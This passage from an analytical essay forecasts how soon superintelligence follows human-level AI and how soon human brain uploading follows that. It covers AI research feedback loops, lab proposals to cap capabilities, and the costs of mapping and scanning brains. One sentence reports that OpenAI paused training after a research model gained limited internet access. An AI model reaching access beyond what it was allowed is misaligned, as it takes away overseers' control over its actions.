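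Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

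This is better evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than about the lag between it and superintelligence. In 2026 AI could do only part of the research, and the lag begins when AI can do practically all of it. A feedback loop that is too weak today could delay human-level AI for years and still run quickly afterwards.

### AI agents at work inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how much of its own research could be done by AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training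 runs and 25 percent of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A doubling in seven months is fast, but it speeds up research less than it seems to. Suppose agents took over 46 percent of all research work and did it instantly. People would still need as long as before for the other 54 percent, so research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest for agents. OpenAI's percentages also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which presumably excludes much of what they thought an agent would get wrong.

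Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents run up bills of up to $23,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI figures in which the share of research computing power used by such agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time, so if that share keeps growing, companies will soon learn whether thinking can replace experiments. Their own accounts would be much better evidence than 27 data points from before 2025.

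### Slowing down on purpose

The estimates above assume that developers go as fast as they can. Chalmers allowed that people might deliberately prevent the next step, and in 2026 leading developers began to discuss doing so.

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its own reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks. Because they came before human-level AI, they could at most delay its arrival. To lengthen the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, developers would have to slow down after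 AI had reached the human level.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants an arrangement that could do this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September Pachocki called on companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. In November he proposed industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

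The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on the company's private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not go past a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI met a specified standard.

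Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to put safeguards in place before each step up. Such a limit would apply to the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, and could in principle prolong it until the safeguards were ready.

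Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with the company's figures and some objections. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o1 have almost the same perplexity score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because of later training. Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to limit only the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also raised the use of outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks.

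Kaplan's objections are about how to measure a limit, and better measures may answer them. Making a limit last ten years seems harder. Several companies in at least two rival countries would have to keep to it while each suspected the others of cheating. Chips would keep accumulating unless the agreement covered them too. If computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year, it would be almost 400 times larger after a five-year halt, and AI development might then make up much of the lost time. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, but they could still use them to sell access to human-level AI, which would be very valuable.

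Governments could enforce a limit more strictly than companies could, and the public might want them to. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A serious AI accident might also lengthen the lag.

### What surveys say about the lag

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains the most quoted survey result. In 2012 and 2013, they asked AI researchers and others interested in the subject to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

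AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Machines counted as "vastly better" than people if they were vastly cheaper, so some respondents may have had something less than superintelligence in mind. Both surveys predate AI agents that do research, and few respondents had any special knowledge of how r might behave. The surveys are useful mainly for showing that well-informed people once thought a lag of more than thirty years quite possible.

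More recent forecasts estimate the chance of acceleration by a given date instead of the lag between human-level AI and superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and better algorithms together) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. A system could do that without the growth rate tripling, so the forecasts are not directly comparable. But the METR forecasts were also made before agents could do much research, and they now look somewhat cautious.

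### A range for the lag

The estimates of r cluster a little above 1 with very wide margins of error, so it is reasonable to consider the loop equally likely to accelerate or fade. If it accelerates, superintelligence probably arrives within two years, although chip shortages and slow progress outside software might delay it to five years or more. If it fades, progress depends on growing hardware and a large workforce of AI researchers who find further advances increasingly difficult, and superintelligence has about an even chance of arriving within ten years.

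The table turns this into rough probabilities, which are judgements rather than the output of a model. The fourth column is the average of the second and third. The last column multiplies that average by the assumed chance that no deliberate limit is still holding AI below superintelligence: 75 percent after 2 years, 80 percent after 5, 85 percent after 10 and 90 percent after 20.

| Superintelligence within | If the loop accelerates | If the loop fades | Equal weights | Allowing for deliberate limits |
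|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65% | 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 5 years | 85% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| 10 years | 95% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| 20 years | 98% | 76% | 87% | 78% |

The median lag is between four and five years without deliberate limits and six or seven with them. The chance that superintelligence follows human-level AI within 10 years is roughly two in three, and the chance that it does so within 20 years is nearly four in five. This is link 1 of the claim. Multiplying the probabilities treats limits and speed as independent, which they probably aren't. Governments would be more likely to intervene if AI were visibly advancing quickly, which would lower the two-year figure.

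A reader who disagrees about r can change the weights. Leaving out deliberate limits, the chance of superintelligence within 20 years rises from 87 to 94 percent if an accelerating loop is given a probability of 80 percent, and falls to 80 percent if it is given only 20 percent. A lasting agreement on limits would make far more difference. An even chance that a limit was still in force after 20 years would lower the final estimate, which includes limits, from 78 percent to about 44.

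Better measurements of efficiency at the leading companies would help most in settling the weights, since Tadepalli found that efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion. It would also help to know whether research slows down when a company moves chips from experiments to agents. If several successive generations of models each arrived faster than the last without a matching increase in chips, that would be strong evidence that r is above 1.

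The estimate also depends on the time between the milestones. Suppose AI automates AI research in 2029 but doesn't match professionals in every other field until 2047. The software loop would then have run for 18 years without producing a system that could replace a good diplomat or psychotherapist. That would suggest that the loop had faded, or had made AI much better at software and little else, and either would point to a longer lag. If the two milestones came within a year or two of each other, improvements in AI research would be carrying over to other work, and the lag would most likely be less than two years.

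## Estimating when brain emulation would come without advanced AI

Link 2 of the claim puts human uploading within 10 to 20 years of human-level AI. Whether that is plausible depends on how much work is left. One way to estimate this is to ask when emulation would arrive if neuroscientists kept today's software, including programs that trace neurons in microscope images, but never got AI that could plan and run the research. AI is unlikely to stop improving, so the date is mainly useful for working out how much AI would have to speed up the research.

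### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both.

Recording brain activity requires a living animal. Researchers can insert electrodes that detect each electrical pulse, or spike, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at once. They can also genetically modify an animal so that its neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This method covers up to a million neurons but is usually too slow to detect single spikes.

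Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The map shows which neurons connect, but not how easily a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse, the contact between two neurons, affects the next cell. Modellers have to get those values from recordings, and they need further recordings to test the resulting model.

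Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard. Their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, says a minimal brain emulation covers nearly all the neurons (95 percent, up from 90 percent in the original report), follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes different types of cell, models each neuron as at least a single point that can fire, and runs on the timescale of spikes. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, because it may still behave nothing like the animal.

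Learning is missing from that list. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the project, also calls for changes in wiring caused by activity, some cells other than neurons, and chemical influences such as hormones. An upload would need these as well, but no existing model has all of them.

### From worm to human

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with those in Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025). The third column gives the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded at once while telling individual cells apart.

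| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring mapped | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 50% | all, in several worms | crawl in a zigzag towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | hold position in flowing water |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | about 1% | all | predict activity in feeding and grooming |
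| Mouse | 70 million | about 2% | 0.2% of the brain | imitate a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | almost none | less than 0.0001%, mostly not proofread | run at full size with guessed wiring |

People who doubt that brain emulation will come soon usually point to the worm C. elegans. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work in which they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. One of the best, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in a body with 96 muscles and reproduces one kind of movement.

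A home computer could run 300 neurons, but researchers lack enough data about what the neurons do. A crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its cells, and the best recordings last minutes. The map is also a poorer guide than it looks. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the map didn't predict, because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

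Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how much more data might help. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict brain activity about 20 steps, or roughly 14 seconds, ahead. Doubling the data cut the error of the best-scaling network by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from around 8,400 worms. Recording that many would be a large task but hardly an impossible one, which supports the view that the field has lacked resources as much as ideas.

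The zebrafish larva is larger but easier to film because it is transparent. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours during nine tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. They expected to finish its wiring map in 2026. Modellers would then have both the activity and the wiring of nearly the whole brain of a single vertebrate. However, the team captured only about one image per second, and some zebrafish neurons fire 40 or 50 times per second.

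With the adult fruit fly it is the other way round. The wiring is complete, but air-filled tubes in the fly's head scatter light, so recordings of individual cells cover only a small part of the brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) therefore built a model almost entirely from the map. Each neuron has a voltage V that leaks back towards a resting level unless other neurons push it up or down:

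τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I,

where τ sets how fast the voltage leaks and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The effect of one neuron on another is the number of synapses between them, times a constant w, with a plus sign if the first neuron excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. All 50 million synapses share the same w, and it was the only number the team fitted to data. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

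With that one adjustment, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments on real flies. This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone reveals a good deal about function. But the team tested circuits that biologists already understood well. The simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model does not include hunger, hormones or learning.

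In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, but people fully proofread only 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. Researchers at Fudan University in China nevertheless simulated all 86 billion human neurons in 2024, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of natural speed. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about computers from the simulation, but very little about that author's mind.

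### The fly that Eon uploaded

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected a fly's brain to a simulated body. Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The 91% figure comes from Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body. Shiu now heads engineering at Eon, holds equity in the company and co-authored the State of Brain Emulation report.

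In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when imaginary dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, into activity in sensory neurons. It then updates the brain model, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly.

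Much of the behaviour comes from the last step. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon uses a handful of them to direct the body's movement. Separate controllers, which other researchers had already trained to imitate walking flies, then move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects, for example, turning speed. The company calls the visual input somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

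The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026) reports the reaction of other neuroscientists. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia argued that almost any random network connected to that body in a similar way might produce a walking fly. Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the point with an absurd example in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They attached a simulated worm brain to the fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

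Reviewers of that paper agreed with its criticism of Eon but pointed out that Brunton's group hadn't tried a worm brain with scrambled connections, which would have shown whether the wiring contributed anything. One reviewer added that walking is rhythmic and many kinds of network produce rhythms, so a worm brain might do much worse at steering by sight. The same control would be informative for Eon's fly. If the fly still found food and groomed at the right moments with its connections shuffled, the wiring map would be contributing nothing to those behaviors.

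The term "emulation" is also doubtful for a more basic reason. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the model must reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, but engineers chose part of the chain from brain to leg in Eon's fly. The brain model on its own comes close to the minimum standard because it has complete wiring and point neurons that fire, though it barely distinguishes types of cell. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested "embodied model" instead. Andregg acknowledged from the start that the fly cannot form long-term memories, since nothing in it changes with experience.

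Better wiring data may replace some of the guesswork. Andregg noted that Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the muscles, because the map it used covers only the brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, of a male fly. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), the map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier map. A modeller can now follow a command from the brain to the neurons that drive the legs instead of inventing a link. The map doesn't show the update rules by which a fly learns.

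### What a map costs

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and compares the trend with budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human map. Those budgets would cover a mouse map at about $14 per neuron and a human map at about $1.16. Schons also considers a $10 billion human map, which would require a cost of 12 cents per neuron.

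If the long-run trend continued, the price would not fall far enough by 2030. It fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in about 2024, halving roughly every five years. At that rate it would reach $1.16 in the late 2050s and 12 cents in the mid-2070s. The project's faster forecast assumes that software will take over proofreading, and there is a good case for that assumption. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging.

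After that, better proofreading helps much less, because imaging is half the cost. Imaging can be made cheaper too. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to twenty times its size, so that an ordinary light microscope shows detail that used to require an electron microscope. The method also lets them stain particular proteins, which would show what type of neuron they are looking at.

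Prices per neuron can mislead when they come from different animals. A fly has about 0.04 cubic millimetres of brain for 140,000 neurons, so a mouse has about 22 times as much tissue per neuron to cut, photograph and check. Proofreading alone has cost about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by about 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons, to get $100 billion for a first human map. The ratio of brain volumes is closer to 2,800, so if imaging costs follow volume, the first human map would cost well over $100 billion at the same prices. The uncompressed images would also take up more than a billion terabytes.

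All of these costs could fall a great deal in thirty years, and none of the steps seems to break a law of physics. A laboratory can photograph dead tissue for as long as its funding lasts, with as many microscopes as it can buy.

### Brains too large to film

Living tissue is much harder to record from. Light gives usable images to a depth of about three quarters of a millimetre, which is enough for a worm, a fly or a fish larva but reaches only the outer layers of a mouse's brain. The best mouse recordings sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion, which is 700 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* estimates that researchers' ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade. At that pace, it would take around 40 years before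 they could sample every neuron that often in a mouse and 85 years in a human, unless physical limits slow progress first. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, if at all. The method is harder still to use in humans because it requires genetically modifying neurons and opening the skull.

Nearly every plan for emulating a human therefore skips most of the recording. Researchers would study small animals in which they can measure everything, learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins, and apply those rules to a scan of a human brain. Whether this works is probably the most important unknown in any forecast. Shiu's fly suggests that structure can predict much of how neurons behave, although the worm experiments suggest that it leaves out signals that matter. Protein maps could supply much of the missing information,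 but nobody knows whether a model would need a few kinds of protein or hundreds.

If knowing a brain's structure is enough to emulate it, the remaining needs are largely money and machines. Otherwise, we could have a perfect map of a human brain for decades without being able to run an emulation from it, as has happened with the worm.

Computing hardware is a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs, and AI companies already run larger clusters. The model would still run slowly, because GPUs spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating.

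### Forecasts and how they have fared

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fish larva or an insect between 2029 and 2034, for about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times as high, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take an extra 20 to 50 years, until the late 2060s to the late 2090s. The first human emulation would be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains.

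The budget and the date are compatible only if mapping gets cheaper, because at current prices a human map alone would cost more than the whole emulation in Schons's estimate. By the project's estimate, the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, so a $30 billion project would equal 60 years of such spending. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give no date for a human emulation in their executive summary, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says only that it is "likely a few decades away".

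Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, estimated when brain emulation would arrive in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range of results. Sandberg's inputs included how much computing power an emulation needs, how quickly computers get cheaper, how much a project can spend, and when scanning and neuroscience will be good enough. The median date was 2064.

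The method has an advantage over guessing a date directly. An emulation needs every ingredient, so the last one to arrive sets the date, and people tend to underestimate how late the last of several uncertain things will be. As an invented example, suppose computing will be ready between 2030 and 2050, scanning between 2030 and 2070, and an understanding of neurons between 2030 and 2080, with every year in each range equally likely. The median dates are 2040, 2050 and 2055, but the median date for having all three is about 2062.

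The method can't improve the ranges. Sandberg could extrapolate computing costs from a long record, but he had no comparable record for predicting when neuroscientists would understand neurons well enough, which now looks like the harder requirement. The median of 2064 is better read as a careful summary of what an informed person believed in 2014 than as a measurement.

Earlier forecasts were mostly too optimistic. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project at MIT to simulate the worm using light to control its neurons, wrote on LessWrong that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2026. OpenWorm, a volunteer effort that began at about the same time, has produced useful software and a simulated worm that crawls but does little else. According to a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk,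 the tools for watching many neurons in a living worm were too primitive at the time. Much like Dalrymple in 2011, its author thinks the tools are now good enough and is starting another worm simulation.

Lack of money can't explain every failure. The Swiss Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and in 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, told a TED audience that simulating a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 Markram won about €1 billion from the European Union for the ten-year Human Brain Project. Blue Brain published partial rat models, the largest with 4.2 million neurons, and the European project produced tools and data, but neither came close to a working human brain. They built large simulations when almost all of the wiring was guesswork, and many neuroscientists objected to the European plan when it began.

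Unlike Markram's plan, Schons's starts with small brains and makes the larger projects depend on success there, which makes his forecast easy to check. If no fish or insect emulation has passed demanding tests by about 2034, including tests on behaviour that its builders didn't use to tune it, emulating a human brain by the late 2040s will be out of reach without a great deal of help from AI.

### Hanson's argument that uploads would come first

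The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and at much greater length in *The Age of Em* (2016), that emulation would probably arrive before AI built by other means, which reverses the order in the claim. *The Age of Em* also describes a society of emulated workers.

A company can run a program from the 1970s on a modern machine without understanding the program. It writes an emulator that makes the new machine respond to each instruction as the old one did. By the same argument, engineers who knew how each type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks, whereas writing a mind from scratch would require people to understand intelligence. Copying a brain would require good scans, good models of cells and fast computers, and all three were improving.

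Hanson supported the second half with an informal survey. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years, while emulation looked possible within about a century.

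The second half has not held up well. Developers found that they could train capable systems on large amounts of text without first understanding intelligence, which was supposed to be the obstacle for AI. Extrapolating from twenty years of slow progress would not have predicted this. By 2026, AI was proving famous theorems and doing a large share of the research at AI companies, while emulation researchers had produced an emulated fly that can't learn.

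The first half was right in principle but made the task look easier than it is. Someone who writes an emulator for an old computer has a manual that lists what every instruction does. Neuroscientists have the worm's wiring diagram but no such manual for its neurons.

Hanson could still be right that emulation will come first if it went very well and AI stalled. Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human is close to 2050, the date that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for AI that surpasses professionals in all non-physical work. But for emulation to come first, the fastest serious forecast for emulation and a middling or slow forecast for AI would both have to be right. Even then, the first emulation would be generic and perhaps unable to learn, so it might not compete well with AI. The chance that uploads of particular people arrive before human-level AI is probably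 below 2 percent.

### A baseline

The estimates below assume that AI never takes over the research. They are judgements based mainly on Schons's range, Sandberg's median and the record of missed dates. The generic emulation in the middle column must behave like a person and be able to learn.

| By | Generic human emulation | Upload of a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| 2075 | 40% | 20% |
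| 2100 | 65% | 55% |

The median is about 2085 for a generic emulation and about 2095 for an upload. Both are later than Sandberg's 2064, because emulating the worm is taking longer than people expected and because whole-brain recording looks unattainable in humans. The extra decade for uploads is a guess, added because researchers could not use data from other brains to fill gaps in the scan of a particular person's brain, so that scan would have to supply nearly everything.

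Someone who thinks a brain's structure is enough to predict its function should move both medians perhaps 20 years earlier, while someone who thinks it isn't should put most of the probability after 2100. A successful emulation of a fish or fly would be good evidence for the first view, particularly if researchers could then scan a second animal and predict how it differs from the first without recording its neurons' activity.

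On these figures, link 2 requires AI to speed up the work considerably, but not absurdly. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, about 60 years of unaided work would remain before the median date for an upload. Finishing that work within 20 years would require an average speed-up of 3 times, and finishing within 10 years would require 6 times. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, 45 years of unaided work would remain, and the required speed-ups would be 2.25 times for the 20-year deadline and 4.5 times for the 10-year one.

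## Estimating how much superintelligence would shorten brain emulation

Without advanced AI, the first upload of a particular person probably wouldn't happen until the 2090s. How much sooner AI could make it happen depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and how much is waiting for tissue, cells and animals. djbinder's 2026 LessWrong memo on whole-brain emulation is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. It assumes superintelligent AI takes over the research, then estimates how long the physical steps would still take.

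These estimates are rough. Anthropic's model Claude drafted most of the appendices, and some of their figures conflict with the main text. For example, one appendix gives 6.5 hours to image a cubic millimetre of brain, while the main text gives 6.5 hours for a thousandth of that volume. The larger numbers therefore need checking against other people's estimates.

### What intelligence can take over

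Tracing neurons in microscope images is the clearest case of work that superintelligence could shorten. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. If AI could trace neurons without human help, the job would need only computing power. By djbinder's estimate, one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would take between 30 and 300 years, so a cluster of 10,000 would finish within eleven days.

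*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes tracing as an even larger obstacle than imaging. It also cites a program whose computing costs are one four-hundredth of what people would charge for equally accurate corrections. Most of this obstacle may therefore disappear before AI reaches human level.

Other steps will probably take AI longer to master. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), David Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart discuss Dalrymple's plan to produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Dalrymple, who gave up on simulating the worm in 2012, expected AI to help first with tracing, then with building models from wiring maps, then with getting more information out of each microscope, then with designing better microscopes. He ranked planning a vast microscope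 factory and repairing everything that breaks in it as the hardest steps to automate.

The participants also worried that researchers might not notice what an emulation is missing. If an emulated mouse freezes when a real one would run, the fault could be in the simulator, the scan or the recordings of the living mouse, and AI could check all of those at once. But the cause could also be a feature of the brain that nobody has thought to measure, and finding it might take a new kind of experiment.

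Some tests of brain emulation software need no biological tissue. Sandberg suggested taking an artificial network that performs a known computation, converting it into imitation brain tissue, simulating a scan of that tissue and trying to recover the computation. A superintelligence could run huge numbers of these tests and remove most errors from the software. It could not discover new biology this way, because the imitation tissue contains only what its designers put in.

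### The scanning arithmetic

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Divided into cubes 10 nanometres wide, that is 5 × 10^17 cubes. A fast electron microscope images up to 200 million of them a second, so one microscope would need about 80 years, and 20 microscopes would need four. The memo describes this as a scan that has already taken place, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and the figure is better read as a calculation. A human brain is 2,400 times as large:

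80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

Collins and colleagues use the same ratio of volumes but a slower machine. The fastest electron microscope in their comparison would take 140 years to scan a mouse brain and 333,000 years to scan a human one. Scanning a human brain in one year would therefore take 333,000 of these microscopes, which would cost about $167 billion at $500,000 each. With a system from 2020, the same scan would have taken 3.6 million microscopes, costing about $900 billion. The equipment cost fell more than fivefold in four years, although the newer speed is a projection.

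Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, could be much cheaper. The best version so far imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. At that rate, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. However, some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer of tissue at a time, collect data 56 times as fast. At that speed, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, or 64,000 in three months.

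Nobody has built this combination, and the fast microscopes do not yet show enough detail. djbinder estimates that, if engineers solved that problem, parts for 16,000 microscopes would cost $0.8–1.6 billion and handling the tissue would take the equivalent of 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up, and each cut could lose information.

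The scan has to show proteins as well as wiring. Proteins in a neuron's outer membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and two synapses of the same shape may contain different proteins. Dalrymple was about 70 percent confident that measuring these proteins would be a serious obstacle. He put the chance of a similar problem with glia, the brain's other main class of cells, at 30 percent. A microscope can now distinguish four to six kinds of protein in one pass, so measuring twenty would take about four passes and raise the total to 64,000 microscope-years.

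In 2023 Dalrymple estimated that expansion microscopy would take 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, at a cost of $120 billion. That is 6 million microscope-years, 375 times djbinder's total, and the difference comes from the assumed speed of the microscopes. Neither estimate is based on a working production line. But an economy that now puts hundreds of billions of dollars into AI could afford even the higher cost, and economies of scale would reduce it. Scanning could take years if the microscopes are slow to build, but it is unlikely to take decades.

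### Whether a much faster scanner is possible

According to djbinder, even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The argument is strongest for living brains. MRI resolves features down to about 100 micrometres, which is thousands of times too coarse, and light doesn't reach deep enough. djbinder adds that reading so much data out of a living brain might damage it.

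The hard part of reading a brain's wiring is getting a sensor close enough to every synapse without harming anything, and no known instrument can do it. The amount of data seems a smaller obstacle. A brain's 170 trillion synapses, at about 100 bits each, come to roughly 2 petabytes. Reading that over a year would require 540 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home internet connection.

There is more room for improvement in scanning dead brains. Powerful X-rays from a particle accelerator penetrate deep into tissue, so technicians would have to cut far fewer slices. Dalrymple calculated that 300 X-ray stations could image an expanded human brain in ten years for about $3 billion, and the dialogue also mentions Logan Collins's estimate that one station would need a single year. For a finer X-ray method that needs no expansion, djbinder estimates millions of years at current speeds.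 This wide range mostly reflects how immature the methods are.

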